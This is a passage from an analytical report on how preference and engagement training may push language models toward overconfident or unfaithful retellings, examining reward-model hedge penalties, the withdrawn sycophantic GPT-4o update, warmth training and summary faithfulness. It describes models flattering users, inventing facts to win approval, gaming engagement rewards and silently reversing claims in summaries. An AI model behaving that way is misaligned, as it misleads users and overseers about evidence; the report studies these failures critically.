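On average, the hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. On the general-knowledge questions, three of the five reward models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

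The penalty hardly changed when the reward model couldn't identify the correct answer, which weakens the argument that the penalty just rewards directness when the answer is known. On the general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for the plain version changed more appropriately on one collection, falling from 85% to 24% when it couldn't identify the answer.

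Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would give the highest reward to high confidence on questions it could answer and to low confidence on the others. The rank correlation between the highest-reward label and the model's own accuracy was 0.35 at best, and almost zero for two of the five reward models.

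The hedge in this experiment differs from the hedges in research. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the speaker's doubt about a question that has a definite answer, so a correct answer is better without it. In "Coffee may prevent strokes", "may" reflects uncertain evidence, so removing it makes the sentence less accurate. A reward model could penalize the first kind of hedge heavily and the second hardly at all. Fein's team did not test retellings of findings, so their figures make a penalty for "may" plausible but do not measure it.

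Length might explain part of the penalty for hedging, because the hedged answers are seven words longer. In a separate test, the four newer reward models gave lower scores to long correct solutions to mathematics problems than to short ones, while the older DeBERTa model preferred the long ones. DeBERTa also had the smallest penalty for hedging. But length probably isn't the main reason, because among the four newer models, those that penalised length the most did not have the largest penalties for hedging.

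Reward models may also favour an overstatement because the user already believes it. Fein's team cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues showing that reward models often prefer an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. They tested whether this persists by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. If the same bias applies to questions about research, someone who asks, "Coffee prevents strokes, doesn't it?" might get a stronger claim than someone who asks what the study found.

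Developers sometimes replace human raters with model judges, which can have the same bias toward confidence. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers from job interviews. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model tested scored the confident ones higher. An interviewer may have some reason to value confidence, but someone summarizing a study has no reason to sound more confident than the evidence supports.

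A judge's instructions also affect its preferences. When Liu and colleagues had models rate summaries for faithfulness and informativeness as well as style, the models ranked the human-written summaries first even more consistently than human annotators had. This suggests that model judges don't always prefer the more polished text.

Even if reward models are shown to be biased, human preferences may not be the only cause of overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several ways of rewarding models for answering mathematics questions. Models rewarded only for correct answers became more overconfident than those whose reward also took their confidence into account, although no rater's preference for bold answers was involved.

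### How a small preference grows in training

Suppose that two retellings of the coffee study differ only in a hedge, and raters choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, describes the Bradley–Terry rule as the standard model of such choices. Under that rule, the lead in reward is the logarithm of the odds of being chosen:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

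As the first section explained, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the probability of an unhedged answer by that of a hedged one cancels the rescaling, which leaves

final odds = starting odds × exp(0.405/β) = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model leaves out the hedge in 30% of its answers, the odds of an unhedged answer start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With β at 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the share of unhedged answers to 39%. With β at 0.1, training multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the share to 96%. The table gives the results for other preferences.

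| Raters choose the unhedged version | Its lead in reward | Unhedged answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | −0.41 | 22% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 32% | 33% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 39% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 49% | 96% |

An experiment would need about 5,000 comparisons to reliably detect a preference for unhedged answers as slight as 52%. Yet training on that preference with β at 0.1 would raise the share of unhedged answers from 30% to 49%. Studies that find no clear preference for exaggeration among a few hundred press releases are therefore weak evidence that training won't increase it.

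The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The hedge is the only difference that affects the reward, and it always has the same value. In practice, length, tone and correctness matter as well, and may matter more.
- The reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly. *RewardUQ* notes that ordinary reward models give a single score and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If only 100 comparisons bear on hedging, a true preference of 60% could easily look like 50% or 70%. With β at 0.1, the predicted share of unhedged answers would then be anywhere from 30% to over 99.9%.
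- Training reaches the ideal solution. Real training usually stops short of it, which would leave the share closer to 30%.
- Rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.
- The 30% applies to each question. If the starting model always dropped the hedge for some findings and never for others, training could not change anything, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

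This formula requires the size of the margin by which a reward model prefers one answer, so the percentages from Fein's experiment can't be used in it. A reward model that prefers the plain answer in 99% of pairs may do so by a wide margin or a tiny one. Anyone with access to a reward model could measure the margin for retellings by scoring pairs that differ only in whether they include "may".

The first row of the table shows that training magnifies a preference for caution just as strongly. If raters chose the hedged version 60% of the time, a β of 0.1 would almost eliminate unhedged answers. Some people prefer caution, including most of those whom Peters and colleagues asked to choose the best wording for a result. But a rater who sees a question and two answers without the study has less reason to value the hedge and may well choose differently.

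## Checking what happens when models are trained on audience approval

In theory, then, training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Several teams have trained models on the approval of an audience, or on something close to it, and measured what else changed. They counted invented numbers, gave quizzes or checked facts, all of which can miss an overstated finding. None scored causal strength, certainty and scope.

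### Posts written for simulated readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment closest to this report's question. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Writing the posts is the task most like retelling research, because the model writes a short version of a source for a wide audience. El and Zou prompted the models to write posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

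For each of 1,024 articles, the model in training wrote two posts. GPT-4o mini played all 20 readers, each with a short biography. Each reader commented on both posts and chose one to like.

El and Zou used these reactions in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the post that most readers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other post. The model then learns to imitate the winners, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Text feedback* adds a second task, in which the model also learns to predict what each reader thought of the two posts. A comment can reveal which part of a post worked, while a bare choice can't. Training minimizes

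loss on the winning post + λ × (sum of the losses on the 20 readers' comments)

where a loss measures how improbable the model finds a text, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight given to the comments.

Neither method uses a reward model or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the formula with β doesn't apply, but we can still estimate the effect of one round. Suppose the model drops a hedge in 30% of its posts, and each reader independently prefers the unhedged version 60% of the time. The two posts will differ in 42% of cases, and in those cases a majority of 20 readers will pick the unhedged one about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Both posts will lack the hedge in another 9% of cases. The winning post will therefore lack the hedge in about 43% of cases (9% + 42% × 0.81). Even if the unhedged post always won, the figure would be only 51%, so one round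 of choosing between two posts is mild pressure compared with what a developer could apply.

The simulated readers preferred the trained models' posts. On 1,024 new articles, they chose the trained Qwen's post over the untrained model's 55.4% of the time after rejection fine-tuning and 57.5% after text feedback. For Llama, the figures were 52.8% and 52.4%.

GPT-4o then judged whether each post contained what El and Zou call disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o flagged.

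| Model and readers | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70 | 2.38 | 4.79 |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86 | 4.39 | 5.66 |

The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media reported in the abstract is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's rate fell under both training methods, and even the trained Qwen had a lower rate than any version of Llama in the main experiment.

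El and Zou also report an average increase of 71% across the two models and two methods. This is the average of the percentage changes, so Qwen has the most influence on it because its starting rate was so low. The average rate rose from 4.7% before training to 5.2% after, an increase of about 11%.

The untrained Qwen scored 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other. It hadn't learned from either audience, so the difference probably comes from generating a new set of posts. El and Zou calculated their error margins by running the judge three times, so the margins don't include this variation. Text feedback raised Qwen's rate in both experiments, so that effect is probably real, but the increase was 189% over one baseline and 77% over the other. Rejection fine-tuning raised the rate in only one experiment.

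In the main experiment, the other harms El and Zou looked for, such as misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric, became more common in both models. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The vague praise is more like overstating a finding than the invented silicone is. But misleading pitches remained rare, rising from 0.9% to at most 1.4% for Qwen and from 2.3% to at most 2.6% for Llama.

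El and Zou tested only the sales task with people. Participants compared 49 pairs of product descriptions by Llama, each with one written before training and one written after training with text feedback. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so simulated approval can carry over to real approval, at least for sales pitches. The test doesn't show whether people would also like the posts with invented numbers. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and might penalize fabrication.

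### What a count of invented numbers misses

For social media posts, the "disinformation" judge checked only whether the post introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. In El and Zou's example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

This test would catch "coffee cuts strokes by 40%" if the article gave no such figure, but it would miss an unsupported claim without a number, such as "coffee prevents strokes". A model could also score better by leaving numbers out, so the fall in Llama's rate could mean that its posts became more faithful or only that they became vaguer.

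El and Zou compared the judge's labels with human labels on 20 of these posts and found two disagreements. Twenty posts are too few to validate rates this low. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean post in 50, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 2%, higher than the 1.66% reported for the untrained Qwen.

Models can strengthen a claim without adding a number. In a preliminary test described in *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models revised cautious, made-up paragraphs to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions went beyond the evidence or removed hedges. When the models had to follow rules meant to prevent this, they still removed 40 hedges without adding a number or a comparison. The test changed the prompt and involved no training, but it shows that a count of invented numbers could miss many removed hedges.

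The rise in Qwen's rate still suggests that training on approval can make a model less faithful to its source, even when the prompt asks for faithfulness. It is weak evidence of how often the same training would change "may" to "does".

### Rewards learned from Reddit votes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model as a reward model, using real people's votes on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. The model predicted whether a comment did well, meaning that its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. Its input included the conversation but not the community's name or the time of posting, and its predictions were correct for 71% of new comments.

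Scott and Roberts then trained six models, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write answers that this reward model scored highly. They used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained each model twice, once with ordinary chatbot conversations as prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

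Scott and Roberts measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before training | Trained with chat data | Trained with Reddit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
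| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six scores fell with chat data. With Reddit data, the Falcon and LLaMA models got worse and the three Pythia models improved. The abstract nevertheless reports that factuality fell "across all conditions".

The Pythia improvements are suspicious. Pythia-1B is about 14 times the size of Pythia-70M, yet after training on Reddit data their scores were almost identical (−5.436 and −5.435) and far better than LLaMA-8B's. Training may have damaged both models in a way that happens to improve their benchmark scores.

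Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict with accuracy comes from the votes, because truthfulness fell even in models that saw no Reddit text during this training. To check whether the training had just made the models forget things, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With chat data, no model lost more than one percentage point. This is reasonable evidence that the Falcon and LLaMA models did not forget much. The Pythia models had scored between 20% and 25% before training, which is no better than guessing among four options, so the exam could not detect forgetting in them.

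Scott and Roberts also trained no model on a reward unrelated to votes, so the drop in truthfulness could be a side effect of this kind of training, whatever the reward. Some other measures improved with chat data. Five of the six models became less toxic, and five became less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts.

TruthfulQA scores are also limited as evidence about retelling, because the test gives the model a question and no source and checks whether it repeats popular errors. A model could correctly answer that the evidence on coffee is weak and still summarize the nurses' study as "coffee prevents strokes". Scott and Roberts did not test calibration either, so their results don't show whether the trained models sounded overconfident.

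### Clicks, hearts and changed opinions

Training on real clicks can exaggerate a style. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou trained a model on 23,437 headlines that had competed for clicks. The headlines came from Upworthy, according to ScienceBlog. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made the language more hyperbolic and narrowed the vocabulary.

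Gligorić and colleagues found that wording does little to predict which Upworthy headline wins, so the training seems to have made the model overuse wording that is only weakly associated with winning. Readers may not have wanted that wording. Wang's team trained another version that also received tested explanations of why headlines succeed. It used less hyperbole, and human evaluators preferred it to the ordinary version by 38% to 31.5%.

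This is the most direct evidence that training on engagement changes language in the suspected direction, but a headline can be hyperbolic without overstating what the study found.

Developers have trained chatbots on engagement since at least 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) proposes rewarding a response when the user keeps sending messages afterward or gives it a high star rating.

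Meta tried a different signal on a much larger model. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and they do so about once in a thousand messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained Llama 3 70B on that reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared versions with no weight, a moderate weight and a large weight on hearts, in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version.

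| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful. Goodbyes also appeared, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

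If users gave slightly more hearts to answers without "may", the same process could remove the word. But Han and colleagues found that users give hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so hearts may carry little information about how to report a study. Han and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy. The helpfulness score can't replace one, because it comes from another reward model, and reward models can favour confident answers. The cheerful tone might itself affect accuracy, and experiments that train models to be warm can test this more directly.

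Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did check facts, though they rewarded persuasion. British adults discussed a political issue with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers used earlier conversations to make two Llama models more persuasive in two ways. In one, they trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In the other, they fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations.

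| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |

Selecting for effect on the audience reduced accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning models to imitate successful conversations did not, but it also didn't make them more persuasive, so it isn't evidence that a developer can gain persuasiveness without losing accuracy.

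The reward model tended to select replies that made more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Similarly, if an audience likes answers full of claims about research findings, training on its approval could produce more overstatement even if nobody prefers an overstated claim to a careful one.

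The fact-checking has limits too. A language model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as accurate. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers, but a mildly exaggerated claim could easily score above 50. The ratings also measure whether a claim is true, not whether it faithfully reports a particular study.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

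The best-known case of training on user approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gives no results that separate the effect of user feedback from the effects of these other changes.

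The tests before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. Their approval was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing that the new reward encouraged.

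OpenAI gives no figures on accuracy, so we can't tell from this episode whether the updated model overstated research. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two earlier versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had trained the two versions differently, but outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused the drop in accuracy.

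In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it also promised to consider blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when tests with users look good. Han and colleagues at Meta advise combining predictions of hearts with other checks, including one for factuality. They also name retention, engagement and trust as targets for future training.

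So both companies planned to keep learning from users, with more safeguards. These statements date from 2025 and may not describe what either company rewards now. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would discourage errors that users eventually discover, such as code that fails, but it would offer less protection against exaggerated findings. Someone who reads that coffee prevents strokes may drink it happily for years and never learn that the study couldn't show this.

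### Summaries before and after preference training

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully the same model summarizes documents at successive stages of training. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except for the claim, which the models accept in one and reject in the other. A model judge decided whether each summary reported the claim faithfully. The table shows how much lower, in percentage points, the rate of faithful summaries was for rejected claims than for accepted ones.

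| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

This is good evidence that preference optimization can change how a model retells a source, because the documents and the judge stayed the same. But these models didn't learn from an engaged audience. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the models' training pairs marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. The models usually changed such claims instead of exaggerating them. When Tulu 3 70B summarized safety and social documents containing claims it rejected, the share of summaries that reported the opposite without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

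The summaries of accepted claims stayed close to fully faithful, but the judge's list of faults includes weakened certainty and not raised certainty. The judge therefore had no obvious category for a summary that made a true claim sound more certain than it did in the source.

Approval can also favour too much caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. The retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of the qualifications it added were redundant. When the prompt asked only for polishing, it added almost no qualifications.

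AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and the scores fell when Liao and colleagues removed only the added qualifications. Human readers in a small study found the same revisions harder to read. Liao and colleagues trained no models, so they can't show where the habit came from. A developer who used such reviewers' scores as the reward would probably get more hedging, but one who used the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested might well get less.

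## Separating the effect of a friendlier style from the effect of retraining

Two teams tested whether a friendlier tone itself makes models less accurate by training models to sound warm and then checking their answers. Both found that accuracy fell, but one attributes the drop to the warmth and the other to the retraining. They disagree largely because they used different control models.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

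Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from the public ShareGPT collection and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers. They told GPT-4o to make the answers empathetic, reassuring and informal without changing any facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers. People rated the fine-tuned models' output as warmer than that of the original models.

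Each model answered questions in its own words before and after this training, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors became more common on all four sets of questions.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam cases) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

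The abstract gives a much bigger figure, "+10 to +30 percentage points". The paper's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), helps explain this range because it lists results for each model on each of 18 types of message. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on four of those types.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
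|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

Losses exceeded 10 points in only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and message, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The abstract therefore describes the worst results, and 7.43 is the better figure to quote. The finding about sadness is also an average that does not hold for every model. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

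### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Most of the models therefore had not simply lost knowledge. But Llama-8B was also the model whose accuracy on plain questions barely fell, so a stable exam score is weak evidence about what causes errors in conversation.

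Length was another possible cause. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals. The judge was told to accept an answer if any part of it was correct, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

The team also used a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation, to ask some of the original models to be warm. This changes the style without retraining. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of retraining. In the 2025 version, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, while Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions.

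The most informative check was a cold control. GPT-4o rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, and the team fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the result. Compared with the original models, the cold ones ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. The 2025 version gives these changes in accuracy for two of the models:

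| Model and message | After warm training | After cold training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, plain question | −9.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-32B, sad user with false belief | −27.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-70B, plain question | −4.8 | +7.1 |
| Llama-70B, sad user with false belief | −10.2 | +4.2 |

Both versions of each model in this table were trained on the same conversations with the same settings, so the style of the answers must have had a large effect on accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training itself explains the loss of accuracy. The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary of the same title (2026) also attributes the errors to the change in tone alone.

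That goes further than a cold control allows, because a cold style might itself improve accuracy. On plain questions, the warm and cold versions of Llama-70B were about 12 points apart, but the warm one had lost only 4.8 points and the cold one had gained the rest. Suppose the team had also trained Llama-70B on the original ChatGPT answers. If that version had lost 4.8 points too, retraining would explain the warm model's whole loss, and directness would have protected the cold model from it. If it had lost nothing, warmth would explain the whole loss. The cold control can't show which of these would have happened.

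Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. The control is also incomplete, because Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, and Llama-8B had no cold version. For GPT-4o, cold training was unstable at the learning rate used for warm training, so the team cut that rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, by more than half. The cold GPT-4o therefore differed from the warm one in having gentler retraining as well as a different style.

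### Training on the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied the missing comparison. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at nearly ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, in three versions. They kept ChatGPT's original answers in the *no-tone* version and rewrote all of them in the *warm* version, using a warm prompt from Ibrahim's study. The *adaptive* version used a tone suited to each request: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine, law and safety, and warm for personal matters.

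The team trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. Both studies used TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, so the table below averages the score changes across those three benchmarks.

| Model | No-tone training | Warm training | Adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

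The three models lost an average of 6.3 points after training that didn't change their tone and 5.9 after training that made them warmer. Some losses elsewhere were much larger, with DeepSeek's GSM8K score falling 27 points without the tone change and 23 with it. If Shi and colleagues had trained only a warm version, they could easily have blamed warmth for all of these losses.

They attribute the damage to *distribution shift*, meaning that the training text differs from the test tasks. ShareGPT consists of long, wandering chats, while most of the tests use single questions with definite answers.

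The no-tone control has its own weakness, because its answers came from the versions of ChatGPT people were using by 2023, while the newer GPT-4o had rewritten the warm ones. If GPT-4o also tidied or corrected the answers, those changes could have offset some harm from the warm tone. The cold control avoids this problem because GPT-4o rewrote both the cold and the warm answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

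Shi's team retrained their models more heavily than Ibrahim's team did. Ibrahim's team trained on 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi's team trained on 15,870 once, about five times as much material. Shi's team also used twice the learning rate that Ibrahim's team used for the open models. Heavier training on unsuitable text should do more general damage, whatever the text's tone, so a no-tone version trained as lightly as Ibrahim's models might have lost much less accuracy.

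The models differ too. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which may forget more easily, while Ibrahim's team used models up to GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both teams retrained on ShareGPT, and Ibrahim's team didn't train a cold version of it as a control.

The difference in tests may matter even more. Ibrahim's models answered in their own words, while Shi's answered TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions. Most of Ibrahim's warm models did as well as before on a multiple-choice exam but made more mistakes in conversation, so Shi's tests could have missed the same problem. Multiple-choice scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) notes that warm training makes models worse at following the answer format.

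Shi and colleagues also did not test their ShareGPT-trained models with sad users or with false beliefs about facts. Their sycophancy test used opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research. The models sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any training, which left little room to get worse. The no-tone results therefore cast doubt on how much of the 7.43-point average comes from warmth, but they provide little evidence about the much larger losses when a sad user states a false belief. The best evidence on those losses is still the cold control, in which Qwen-32B lost almost nothing.

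### Matching the training data and the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues then trained the same three models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, in subjects including mathematics, logic, medicine, safety and counselling. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one warm throughout and the other with a tone suited to each subject.

This training did much less damage. On the three tests that both studies used, the average loss was 0.6 points with uniform warmth and 1.9 with adapted tone. DeepSeek's GSM8K score didn't fall. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the match between training and tests, and note that it worked despite the smaller dataset. But a smaller dataset also changes the model less, which helps avoid damage. Because they changed the amount and the content of the data together, the experiment can't show which helped more. Some examples also came from the tests' own training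 sections, so part of the benefit may come from practice. Practice can't explain all of the benefit, because scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA held up too, and neither supplied training examples.

The experiment had no version without a tone, so it can compare only the two tones with each other. Their scores differed most on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one prompt, for example, the model is told to write a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. The table gives the honesty scores as percentages.

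| Model | Before training | Uniform warmth | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Uniform warmth lowered every model's MASK score and left it 7 to 29 points below that of the version with adapted tone. The test used only 125 prompts, so chance could explain the 7-point gap but probably not the 29-point one. After the ShareGPT training, adapted tone also scored 3 to 28 points higher than uniform warmth in all three models. Shi's own results therefore show that tone can affect honesty even when the underlying questions are the same.

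After the ShareGPT training, the warm models scored higher on MASK than the no-tone models in all three cases, so these results don't show that warmth is worse than no particular tone. Learning from the firm corrections and professional refusals in the adaptive answers may have helped more than avoiding warmth did.

Adapting the tone also had drawbacks. In the matched training, every model did at least as well on TruthfulQA and MedQA with uniform warmth as with adapted tone. After the ShareGPT training, the adaptive models sounded less empathetic on counselling questions than they had before any training, although their training prescribed warmth for such questions. Llama's empathy score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.47 to 3.36 with adapted tone and rose to 4.28 with uniform warmth. A developer who wants a comforting chatbot might therefore prefer uniform warmth.

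### Which claims survive

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors than the originals, and the control models trained to be cold give good evidence that style affected the number of errors. But the study doesn't support their claim that warmth alone accounts for the increase, because they didn't train a version on the original answers. The 7.43-point increase therefore includes the effects of both a warmer style and retraining.

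Shi and colleagues show convincingly that retraining small models on ordinary conversations can make them less accurate, even without added warmth. But the claim in their abstract that warmth "is not the root cause" is too strong as a general statement, because they didn't repeat the free-form tests in which Ibrahim's models did worst, and their honesty scores depend on tone.

Prompting can change a model's style without retraining it. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a warm system prompt, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. The same prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, but raised its GSM8K score from 39% to 65%. However, the warm and neutral prompts differed in more than warmth, because only the neutral one included an instruction to focus on accuracy. TriviaQA scoring also required an exact match, so a chatty paraphrase of the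 right answer could count as wrong. Still, the results make it unlikely that a warm style has the same effect on accuracy for every model and task.

The finding that sadness does extra harm to the accuracy of warm models may also hold for some of them, but not all. Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to questions for two of their models trained on matched data. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 5 points for the warm Llama and 1 point for the warm DeepSeek, compared with 4 points for each model before training.

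### Warmth is not the same as engaging explanation

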